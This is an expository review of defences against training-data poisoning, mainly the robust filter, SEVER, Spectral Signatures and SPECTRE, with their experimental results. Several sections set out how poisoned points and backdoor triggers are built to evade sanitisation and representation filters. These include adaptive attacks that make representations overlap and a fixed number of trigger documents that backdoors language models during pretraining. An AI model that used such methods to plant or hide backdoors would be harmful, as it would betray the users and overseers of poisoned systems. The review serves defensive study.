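In the test on means, 90% of the points came from a Gaussian with mean 1 in every coordinate and variance 1 in every direction, and 10% were outliers. The number of dimensions ran from 100 to 400, with 1,000 points per dimension. Half of the outliers had coordinates of 0 or 1, chosen at random. The other half were zero in all but two coordinates, one of which was sometimes 12. Most outliers were no further from the true mean than a typical inlier, but they averaged below 1 in almost every coordinate, so they moved the plain mean by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400.

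The experiments compared the excess error of the filter with that of five other methods: the plain mean, pruning of extreme points, the geometric median, Lai and colleagues' estimator, and RANSAC, which makes estimates from many random subsamples and keeps the best. Excess error is the amount by which an estimate's error exceeds that of the inliers' mean. It grew with the dimension for pruning, RANSAC, the geometric median and the plain mean. Lai and colleagues' estimator did far better, and the filter did best, with almost no excess error. Sampling error was also small, at about 0.03 in every dimension tested.

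The covariance tests used 5% outliers, between 10 and 100 dimensions, and only 200 points for each dimension, because the computers ran short of memory. In one test, all the outliers sat exactly at the centre of the data. Pruning extreme points can't remove them, and they lower the variance by 5% in every direction, which adds up to a relative Frobenius error of 0.5 in 100 dimensions. The covariance filter can find them because an inlier's squared distance from the centre is about 100, give or take 14, and theirs is zero. In the other test, the inliers had a much larger variance in one direction, and the outliers had a similar spike in a different direction. (The paper gives the inliers' extra variance as 10 in the main text and 100 in the appendix.)

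In the higher dimensions, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001, compared with 0.1 to 2 for Lai and colleagues' method. The other methods did much worse. With 20,000 points in 100 dimensions, sampling error alone would be about 0.7, so the filter came very close to an estimate that was itself rough. The theoretical sample size is about d²/ε², or 4 million points in this case, so the filter may need much less data in practice than the theory requires.

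### The map of Europe

In 2008, Novembre and colleagues found that genetic data from 1,387 Europeans closely resembles a map of Europe when plotted along its two directions of largest variance. A few outliers can change those directions and ruin the resemblance. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial points.

The map disappeared when Diakonikolas and colleagues used the plain covariance, with or without first pruning extreme points. RANSAC and three robust versions of principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of large variance, also failed to recover it, though two of those three were too slow for the full dataset and ran only on a subsample. Only the filter and Lai and colleagues' method produced a recognisable map, and Diakonikolas and colleagues thought the filter's map was less distorted.

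They judged the maps by eye and called the experiment a proof of concept. The artificial points followed a simple pattern, but most of the other patterns they tried gave similar results.

### Fewer points and real embeddings

In 2025, Anderson and Phillips independently repeated the 2017 test on means, with the same kind of outliers but far less data. The original filter failed until there was enough data, then abruptly began to work. With their corrected stopping limit, its estimate was close to the inliers' mean at every sample size.

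Another test used a simpler attack, with 10% of the points in a cluster at the same distance from the mean as the inliers. With 200 points in 500 dimensions, the plain mean had an error of 2.74 and the corrected filter had an error of 1.69. The mean of the 180 inliers would have an error of about 1.67, so the corrected filter could hardly have done better.

In another test, the adversary deleted the most extreme points on one side and added none. No method beat the plain mean, since there were no poisoned points to remove.

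Results were mixed when the inliers were not Gaussian. On one heavy-tailed distribution, the corrected filter was more accurate than the mean of the clean data, which a few extreme inliers can skew. When the inliers formed three separate clusters, the filter became much less accurate as the share of outliers rose. Anderson and Phillips suspect it was deleting an entire cluster.

The filter did worst on embeddings from language models. Anderson and Phillips used ChatGPT to generate 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means a branch of study. Four language models turned each use of the word into an embedding of 384 to 768 numbers. The task was to estimate the mean of the farmland embeddings after mixing in some of the branch-of-study embeddings. Even with the corrected limit, the filter failed badly on all four models, and it did worse than the plain mean when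 there were no outliers.

Scaling is a likely cause. Anderson and Phillips divided the data by a single number to make the average variance 1. In 768 dimensions, this makes the total variance 768, and for 400 points their stopping limit is about 8.3. The filter therefore keeps deleting points as long as any direction has more than 1.1% of the total variance, which is probably common in real embeddings. Whitening would fix this, but 400 points are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions.

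Quantum entropy scoring used the same scaling and limit, yet it nearly matched the mean of the clean embeddings. Without an extra rule that stopped it after it had removed twice the assumed fraction of outliers, however, it also did badly. Neither this rule nor other ways of choosing which points to prune helped the ordinary filter much, so Anderson and Phillips attribute that filter's poor results to its reliance on a single eigenvector.

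### SEVER on regression

The SEVER experiments of 2019 covered ridge regression and support vector machines. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with six baselines:

- no defence;
- removing examples whose features are far from the mean;
- removing examples with a high loss;
- removing examples with a long gradient;
- removing examples whose gradient is far from the average gradient;
- RANSAC, for which they reported the lowest test error that any of its subsamples achieved.

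Choosing RANSAC's model by its test error favoured RANSAC, because a defender cannot choose a model that way. The four baselines that remove examples by score discarded as many examples as SEVER did.

The regression tests used two datasets. One was synthetic, with 5,000 training examples and 500 features. The other was taken from ChEMBL, a database used in drug discovery, and had 3,084 training examples, 1,000 test examples and 410 features for predicting activity levels. The outliers came from the ridge attack described earlier, which pushes every prediction towards zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack to defeat the baselines and reported the median of three runs.

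With 10% outliers in the drug data, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 for a model trained on the clean data. SEVER's error was therefore 0.19 higher than the clean model's, while the best baseline's was 0.28 higher. Most of the baselines that removed examples did worse than no defence, because they deleted mostly good data and left the outliers with more influence.

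Some of SEVER's extra error may come from losing genuine data. Its settings removed about 680 examples to catch 308 outliers, so at least 370 of the removed examples were genuine.

SEVER had a clear advantage only above about 1.5% outliers on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. The attack did little below roughly 2% and 5%, respectively. With very few outliers, every method beat the model trained on all the clean data, apparently because the drug data contained a few natural outliers that were worth removing.

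The synthetic regression was also an easy case for SEVER. Its label noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so clean gradients are close to zero once the model fits well. At a 10% poisoning rate, outliers would need gradients about six times the clean standard deviation to move the parameters by even 0.1. The drug data was noisier, which makes poisoned points harder to detect.

### How coordinated points pass sanitisation

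For classification, Diakonikolas and colleagues used an attack algorithm from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Koh and colleagues tested five sanitisation defences, which score each training example by how unusual it looks, discard the most unusual and train on the rest.

Two of the five defences rely on properties of the dataset that a small group of points can change. One discards examples that are far from their nearest neighbours. An adversary can evade it by placing the poisoned points close together, even if the group is far from the rest of the data. The other defence finds the few directions that hold most of the variance and discards examples that lie far from the subspace they span. A tight group of poisoned points can pull one of those directions towards itself, which brings the points close enough to the subspace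 to be kept. This defence accepts large variance along a top direction as normal, although the filter would treat it as a possible sign of poisoning.

The other three defences measure distance from the class average, distance along the line between the two class averages, and loss. A group making up 3% of the data changes these measures much less. The adversary can therefore search for the most harmful points within the cutoffs. An exact search is intractable, but Koh and colleagues found shortcuts. They proved that, for a two-class support vector machine, copies of two distinct points can do as much harm as a more varied attack. Another shortcut starts from a bad model that still fits the training data well and looks for poisoned points that would lead training to that model. These points have low loss, so they pass a check on loss.

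With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite the defences. Older attacks, designed without any defence in mind, failed against the same defences. Koh and colleagues assumed a strong adversary who knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and that nobody reads the examples, some of which might look odd to a person.

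### SEVER on spam

The spam dataset came from Enron emails, with 4,137 used for training and 1,035 for testing, and had 5,116 features. Diakonikolas and colleagues also made a synthetic classification dataset with 500 features. They ran the attack with many settings and reported the most damaging results. The table also includes the drug data.

| Test | Outliers | Clean data | SEVER | Baselines |
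|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity, squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Synthetic classification, worst attack on SEVER | up to 3% | 5.8% | at most 9.05% | worse than SEVER |
| Enron spam, worst attack | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |
| Enron spam, worst attack, two rounds | 3% | 3% | 13.53% | worse than SEVER |
| Enron spam, six hardest attacks, three rounds | 3% | 3% | at most 7.4% | not reported |

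In its worst result with 1% outliers, SEVER misclassified 76 of the 1,035 test emails, while the baselines misclassified between 139 and 212 in theirs. A classifier trained on clean data would misclassify about 31. Each baseline failed badly against at least one attack, though no attack defeated all of them.

With 3% outliers and two rounds of removal, SEVER's error stayed at or below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks. The other six, including the one behind the 13.53% error, were the masking attacks described earlier, which needed a third round. (The paper mentions 96 settings for the attack but counts 48 attacks here, without explaining the difference.)

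On the synthetic data, the attack that most hurt the loss-based check raised its error above 30% with only 1.5% outliers. Under the same attack, SEVER nearly matched the classifier trained on clean data.

### How demanding the tests were

The experiments tested SEVER against a weaker adversary than its theorem allows, one who could add examples but not delete them. An adversary who does both can shift a mean without raising the variance, as the discussion of Gaussian data showed. The experiments don't measure how much this would hurt SEVER.

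The defender had information she would not have in practice, including the true fraction of outliers, which every defence received, and clean data for tuning the penalty on large parameters. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make a classifier more vulnerable to poisoned data. The third round on the spam data came after the test errors had shown that two rounds were not enough, and the paper reports its effect only on the six attacks that had caused trouble. A defender with no clean test set would have to notice the problem from the scores.

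Diakonikolas and colleagues looked for attacks that hurt SEVER. For regression, they tuned the ridge attack's two free parameters to maximize SEVER's error on the drug data, and report that the error remained fairly small. For classification, they used the most damaging of 56 attacks on the synthetic data at each outlier fraction, and did the same with the Enron attacks.

These attacks are a weaker test than an attack built around SEVER's own score. The classification attacks came from work on evading other defences, including checks on distance and loss, which were two of the baselines. Nobody searched for the most harmful points that would keep the variance of the gradients low in every direction. SEVER's worst results therefore cover only a fixed family of attacks, and an attack designed against SEVER could do more damage.

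The tests also covered only linear models, although the paper presents SEVER as suitable for neural networks.

### Stealthy poisoning in regression

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, reported much poorer results for SEVER. They ran SEVER themselves, alongside several other defences:

- Huber regression, which limits the influence of examples with large errors;
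- TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the examples with the smallest errors;
- Proda, which fits many models to small random groups, refits each to the examples it predicts best and keeps the most accurate;
- DUTI, which uses a small trusted set to find the examples responsible for mistakes;
- BayesClean, their own method, which rejects examples whose labels are too far from the prediction, given the model's uncertainty.

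Their attack is designed to raise the model's error, with a penalty for points that lie far outside the normal scatter around the clean regression line. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the balance between damage and stealth. At 1 only damage counts, and at 0.1 stealth matters most. Stealthier attacks do less damage to an undefended model. The adversary knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so this attack was not tailored to SEVER's score either.

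The four datasets covered loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use, and had 253 to 9,868 training examples and 13 to 88 features. Poisoned examples replaced up to 45% of the training set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues averaged results over ten random splits and measured each defence by how much it reduced the test error. They report most of the results as graphs rather than numbers.

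SEVER, TRIM and Proda mostly worked well when little of the data was poisoned and poorly when much of it was. Even against attacks not designed to be stealthy, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and did harm above that. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences left the model worse than it would have been with no defence. Results were generally even worse for small neural networks. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned.

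The argument about gradients predicts the decline at high fractions. At 5% poison, the poisoned gradients must be on average 19 times as long as the clean ones to cancel them. They need to be only 2.3 times as long at 30% and 1.5 times at 40%, so the two groups become hard to tell apart.

The harm at low fractions may have a simpler cause. Because the tests went up to 45% poison, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences that need a removal fraction to reject 40% of the training set. If only 5% is poisoned, such a defence must throw away at least 37% of the clean data, even if it ranks every example perfectly. On the Boston data, rejecting 40% would leave about 150 examples. A stealthy attack does little damage, so losing that much clean data could easily outweigh the benefit of removing the poison. The study therefore gives little idea of how SEVER would do against stealthy poison with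 a sensible estimate of ε.

These datasets also have few features, and SEVER's main advantage over simpler checks is in high dimensions. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind defences such as SEVER rarely hold when attackers try to avoid detection. But SEVER's theorem allows any outliers, including stealthy ones. It limits their number, and its proof as written covers datasets with at most about 8% outliers.

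DUTI also did well on most of the datasets with the help of its trusted examples, but it did poorly on the Boston data, where it had only eight.

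## Filtering learned representations to remove backdoored examples

Unlike most of the attacks described so far, which make a model less accurate, a backdoor attack leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. The adversary adds a trigger, such as a few coloured pixels, to some training images and gives them a label of his choice. A network trained on this data assigns that label to almost any image that contains the trigger. Testing the network on clean data does not reveal the problem, so the defender has to look for the poisoned examples in the training set.

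Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) adapted the filter to this task in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They applied it to the network's representations, the lists of numbers that an inner layer computes for each input.

### Why pixels and words are poor inputs for a filter

Most of the experiments on backdoors use CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number ranges from 0 to 1, a one-pixel trigger changes three of them by at most 1 each. When 5% of the images with some label carry the trigger, it adds at most 0.0475 × 3, or about 0.14, to the variance in any direction. Natural differences between images produce much more variance. If overall brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1, it produces a variance of about 31 along the direction in which all the pixels brighten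 together.

Tran and colleagues ran their filter directly on the pixels and found the signal too weak to detect, even though poisoned images usually also show the wrong kind of object for their label. It stayed too weak even when they turned off the random flips and shifts that training normally applies, which would move the trigger around. Text has a similar problem, because a trigger phrase changes a few word counts, while a document's length and topic change hundreds.

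To fit the poisoned examples, a network has to classify a car with the trigger as, say, a cat. Nothing else in the image supports that label, so training amplifies the trigger's effect on the inner layers. In one test by Tran and colleagues, the top singular value of the clean cat representations, which measures their spread along the direction where they vary most, was 1,017. Adding poisoned cars labelled as cats raised it to 1,884. The second singular value was then 1,031, close to the old top value, so the poison had created one new dominant direction. The poisoned and clean examples separated clearly along this direction but overlapped heavily when compared by the length of their representations or along a random direction.

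### The Spectral Signatures procedure

The defender needs an upper limit m on the number of poisoned examples. The procedure, called Spectral Signatures, then has seven steps:

1. Train the network on the whole training set.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all the examples with that label.
3. Subtract their mean from each one.
4. Find the top right singular vector of the centred representations.
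5. Score each example by its squared projection onto this vector.
6. Remove the 1.5m examples with the highest scores from each label.
7. Retrain the network from scratch on the remaining examples.

The procedure uses the same score as the ordinary filter, but it has only one round of removal and no stopping limit. It therefore removes examples from every label, including those with no poison. With ten labels and m = 500, it deletes 7,500 of 50,500 images, at most 500 of which are poisoned.

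Tran and colleagues also tried several robust training methods, including SEVER, and found that they could not reliably detect the poisoned examples. They give no details. One likely reason is that a network with a backdoor fits its poisoned training examples well, so their gradients are small.

The theory behind the procedure requires the clean and poisoned examples to be far apart. If ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned, Tran and colleagues call the two groups ε-spectrally separable when, for some distance t from the overall mean along the top eigenvector, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond t and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie within it. They prove that such a distance exists if both groups have variance at most σ² in every direction and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart.

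That distance is 7.7σ for 10% poison, 11σ for 5% and 24.5σ for 1%. It grows as the poison gets rarer because a few points add little variance even when they are far away. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may also work at shorter distances.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues report 16 main runs, in which they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. They call these amounts 5% and 10% poison, but the poisoned images make up only about 0.5% and 1% of the whole dataset. The images came from another class and carried a small coloured mark. Before filtering, the models gave the adversary's label to between 74% and 99.9% of test images with the mark.

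The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained. After retraining, the attack in that run succeeded on 2.0% of marked images, while a network trained on clean data made the same mistake on 1.2% of them. In all 16 runs, the attack's success rate after retraining was within one percentage point of the clean network's rate, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%.

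They also merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to increase the natural variance within a label. The filter still removed all the poisoned cars labelled as pets. When they reversed the attack and labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most six remained.

Because the researchers had planted the poison themselves, they could count the examples that the filter missed.

### How natural variance can hide the poison

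Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) later tested Spectral Signatures in *SPECTRE*, using a one-pixel trigger on the same dataset and varying the number of poisoned images. With 125, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. With 64 to 256, Spectral Signatures failed to produce a clean network. It removed clean images and left poisoned ones, so the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. Spectral Signatures removed the backdoor completely only with 512 or more poisoned images.

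*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images in which the trigger is not visible. It gave the filter an advantage by specifying which class contained the poison. There were 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter removed 135. Removing 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images. In most tests the filter caught none, so the poisoned images tended to score lower than the clean ones.

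According to Hayase and colleagues, such failures occur when clean representations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose, for example, that representations have two coordinates and that the clean ones have variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The adversary poisons 5% of the examples, which shifts their representations by 4 along the second coordinate only.

The variance along the first coordinate is still 100, and along the second it is 1 + 0.0475 × 16, or about 1.76. The top eigenvector therefore points along the first coordinate, where poisoned and clean examples look the same. With 1,000 examples, Spectral Signatures would remove 75 and catch about 4 of the 50 poisoned ones, no more than random removal would.

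If the defender knows the clean covariance, she can whiten the data, rescaling it so that clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. Here she divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances become 1 and 1.76, so the top eigenvector now points along the second coordinate. Removing the 75 highest-scoring examples then eliminates about 47 of the 50 poisoned examples, along with 28 clean ones.

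Whitening helps only if the poison has little effect on the covariance estimate. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the poisoned data would rescale both variances to 1, including the excess that the poison produced, so no direction would stand out.

### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues therefore combined Spectral Signatures with the robust estimators described earlier. Their method, SPECTRE, first identifies the label that the adversary is targeting, so it doesn't have to delete examples from the other labels. For that label, it takes these steps:

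1. Project the representations onto their top k singular vectors.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with the robust filters for Gaussian data.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Compute quantum entropy scores, which combine several high-variance directions, with α = 4.
5. Remove the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores, where n is the number of examples with the target label, and retrain.

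The first step is necessary because robust covariance estimation needs about d²/ε² examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion examples, but each label had only 5,000. If k is too small, this step can remove all trace of the poison, as keeping only the top direction would in the two-coordinate example. If k is too large, heavy-tailed clean directions can distort the covariance estimate, and Hayase and colleagues found that filtering can fail completely even at a moderate value such as 60. They use a separate algorithm to choose k.

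The choice of score also matters after whitening. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring along the top direction alone left 118 in the data, squared distance left 3, and the quantum entropy score left none. With 250 poisoned images split between two triggers, the same scores left 97, 69 and 30.

In the one-pixel test, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images, including those at which Spectral Signatures had failed. The theorem for the robust estimators doesn't explain this, because it requires about 40,000 examples, ignoring constants, even with only ten dimensions and 5% poison. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* analyzes a different set-up, in which a second network trains only on filtered data and stops training early. It proves that this set-up prevents backdoors in a simplified setting when the filter is SPECTRE.

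In other tests, SPECTRE's results vary by dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against an attack on methods that compress a large training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On a third image dataset, STL10, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though it was given the class to examine.

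### Attacks that make the representations overlap

Both methods assume that a network will represent poisoned and clean examples differently. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that an adversary can weaken this difference by changing the training data alone. They designed two adaptive attacks that discourage the network from relying on the trigger by itself. The network then represents a poisoned image partly by its ordinary content, so the representations of poisoned images mix with those of clean ones.

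They compared these with six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images with the target label. The adaptive attacks also altered some images without changing their labels. The figures are averages over three repetitions.

| Defence | Poison removed, existing attacks | Poison removed, adaptive attacks | Attack success after retraining, existing attacks | Attack success after retraining, adaptive attacks |
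|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 89.0% to 99.9% | 76.5% and 97.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% and 10.0% | 1.1% to 96.4% | 62.0% and 93.1% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% and 0% | 0.8% to 7.7% | 69.0% and 94.8% |

SPECTRE defeated all six existing attacks while removing only 0.2% of the clean data, but it was almost useless against the adaptive attacks. Two other defences that look for clusters in the representations removed none of the adaptive poison.

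These attacks have limits that help the defender. The adversary has to keep the number of poisoned images moderate, because with 1,000 the network learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway and the attacks became much easier to detect. Stealth can also make an attack less effective. Before any defence, one of the adaptive attacks succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary attack it was based on. Making the adaptive attack stealthier lowered its success rate to 56.5%.

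The two groups also did not overlap completely when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best separating boundary. A better filter might exploit the remaining difference, but a defender without the labels may not be able to find the boundary. Qi and colleagues also cite attacks that remove the difference entirely when the adversary controls the training process. Someone who downloads a trained model could face such an adversary.

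### Is a trigger different from an ordinary feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection. They pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images still looked fairly plausible and their labels were correct, but a network trained on them was more likely to classify other images as cats when a hat was added. An adversary may not even have to change the training data, because a network trained on the original ImageNet tends to classify an image as a tennis ball if someone adds a tennis ball to it.

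A defender who assumes nothing about the clean data or the attack has no basis for calling the hat a backdoor and the tennis ball a normal feature. The filter had the same difficulty with a small group of genuine but unusual people in the European genetic data. Every defence needs some assumption, and an adversary who knows that assumption can try to violate it.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one training example that contains it greatly changes the network's predictions on other examples that contain it. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an adversary could use that feature as a more effective trigger. An attack can therefore evade a defense based on this assumption only if its trigger is weaker than a natural feature already in the data.

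To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, usually half. They used the results to estimate how each training example affects predictions on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another and removed the examples that appeared most often in these groups.

In eight tests, the undefended networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. With this defence, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, about the same as for clean images. With Spectral Signatures, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 13% to 86%. SPECTRE did worse than Spectral Signatures in all six tests with reported results, the opposite of what Qi and colleagues found. Networks trained with SPECTRE were slightly more accurate on clean images, which may mean that it removed too few examples.

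This method needs 100,000 training runs, which is too many for large models. A defence that needs less compute did better in six of the eight tests, but it assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

The new assumption can also fail. In one test, half of the poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this. But the researchers diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned examples, which a defender could not have done.

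### Fine-tuning data for code models

Researchers have also tested these methods on language models that work with code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned data for fine-tuning, which here meant further training an existing model to summarise Python functions. Each poisoned function contained a harmless piece of extra or altered code as the trigger, and its summary was always the same false sentence. Without a defence, the backdoor worked every time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

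They tried three types of trigger: fixed, randomly generated from a set of grammar rules, and adapted to each function. They filtered with the usual settings for code, which score examples along ten singular vectors instead of one, and with the best of 28 combinations of settings. Each cell of the table gives the attack's success rate after filtering and retraining, first for the usual settings and then for the best ones.

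| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Random | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The best settings lowered the success rate in five of the nine cases, though the paper reports six. But Le and colleagues found those settings by retraining a model for each combination of settings and testing it with the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, so the figures for the best settings show what is possible rather than what she should expect.

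At 1% poison, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time on average when the filter used one to three singular vectors, compared with 11% when it used ten or more. This is probably because rare poison adds little variance, so its direction may rank well below the top few. At 5% and 10% poison, using fewer vectors worked slightly better, but the difference was well within the uncertainty of the results.

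Removing most of the poison didn't reliably stop the attack. At 5% and 10% poison, the share of poisoned examples removed had almost no correlation with the attack's success after retraining. This is partly because removing nine tenths of the poison from a dataset that is 10% poisoned still leaves about 1% of the remaining data poisoned, and 1% was enough for the backdoor to work every time. The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted the outcome better, but a defender can't calculate either share.

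Qi and colleagues found that the effect of filtering depends heavily on the attack. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned examples in each of two existing attacks they tested, but after retraining, one attack succeeded 1.1% of the time and the other 96.4%.

Le and colleagues also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code. At 1% poison, the usual settings left success rates of 100% for the fixed and random triggers and 25% for the adapted one. Using 50 singular vectors reduced the rate to 50% for the random trigger and 12.5% for the adapted one, but didn't help with the fixed trigger. All these rates are multiples of one eighth, so the number of triggered test functions may have been very small.

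### Examples in prompts

A user can give a language model a few labelled examples in the prompt instead of training it, and an adversary may be able to alter those examples. Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, applied spectral filtering to the 50,285 tweets about a respiratory virus from which they drew such examples. They changed words or inserted negations in some tweets, then removed the tweets that scored highest along the top singular vector of the embeddings.

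The results don't show that the filter can tell poisoned tweets from clean ones. It flagged 874 tweets whether 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pool was poisoned. The reported detection rate is the number of tweets flagged divided by the number poisoned, so it fell from 7.0% to 1.7% as the poisoned share grew. It doesn't measure how many of the flagged tweets were poisoned. At 100%, any flagged tweet would count as a success.

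Reported accuracy also rose slightly under poisoning, from 33% to 37%, so there was no measured loss of accuracy for the filter to reverse. According to the paper, a placeholder function simulated the model's predictions for demonstration purposes, so it is unclear how many of the figures came from a real language model.

### Speech commands

In speech data, the labels can mislead a filter. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a dataset of one-second recordings of spoken commands. The adversary added a quiet clap to 10% of the recordings in a large class of miscellaneous words and relabelled them as "left". When test recordings from that class contained the clap, the trained classifier labelled 99.75% of them as "left".

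Spectral Signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones. The attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and overall accuracy fell from 87% to 71%. Much of this failure is probably because the adversary had added about 5,400 poisoned recordings to the target label, "left", which had only about 3,600 genuine ones. The method looks for a small group of outliers within each label, so it cannot be expected to work when poisoned recordings make up roughly 60% of a label.

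Thebaud and colleagues instead trained a second network without any labels, so the false labels could not influence its representations. They grouped the recordings into 1,000 clusters and removed every recording whose label differed from the most common one in its cluster. A miscellaneous word with a clap, falsely labeled "left", was usually grouped with other miscellaneous words and therefore removed. After they refined the clusters and filtered again, the method had removed 99.7% of the poisoned data and 5.5% of the clean data. The attack's success rate fell to 0.25%, the same as with a perfect filter.

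This defence relies on the poisoned examples having the wrong labels. It provides no basis for removing the cats with hats, because their labels are correct.

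## Harm that the guarantees do not cover

The theorems for the filter and SEVER bound how far an attack can move a mean or, for suitable models, raise an average loss. An attacker may instead want to get one particular email past a spam filter, make a model fail for one group of people, or plant a hidden trigger to use later. Each can do serious harm while barely changing these averages.

For a linear classifier, SEVER's bound on the excess loss is at best of order √ε. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, √ε is 1.6%, ignoring constants. A classifier could misclassify every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and still satisfy that bound.

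### 250 points in a million

Suppose a dataset has a million points in 1,000 dimensions, the inliers have variance 1 in every direction, and 250 of the points are poisoned. Sampling noise hides any direction whose excess variance is below √(d/n), which is 0.032 here. Shifting all 250 points by s units in the same direction adds about 0.00025 × s² to the variance in that direction. The adversary can therefore move them about 11 standard deviations before the top eigenvalue rises above 1.06, the level that clean data produces.

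At that distance the points move the mean by 0.00025 × 11.2, or 0.0028. The ordinary sampling error is 0.032, more than ten times as large, so missing the points makes little difference to an analyst who wants only the mean.

An analyst who knew the direction could immediately pick out the poisoned points, because the most extreme of a million Gaussian values is usually only about 5 standard deviations from the mean. The filter misses them because it has to search all directions and uses only variances. A neural network trained on the same data isn't limited in this way. It may learn that anything far out in this direction belongs to the class the adversary chose, and no theorem about the mean rules that out.

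In general, k poisoned points can go undetected out to a distance of about (dn)^(1/4)/√k. A fixed number of poisoned points is therefore easier to hide in a larger dataset, and the distance doubles if the clean data grows 16-fold. We might hope that the points also become less effective.

### Backdoors from a fixed number of documents

Experiments on language models suggest otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed number of poisoned documents, whereas earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest model therefore trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

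They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and trained every configuration three times, which made 72 models in all.

The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

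The AI company Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its graphs show that the two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full set contained 250 or 500. By the formula above, with 20 times as much clean data, the same number of points could go undetected about twice as far out. The extra clean data did not weaken the attack in these tests.

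Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the attack worked.

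The main result concerns producing gibberish, a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that more harmful ones may not follow the same pattern. The study did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues left defences to future work. A basic check for readable text would probably catch documents that are half gibberish.

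### Later work on more harmful backdoors

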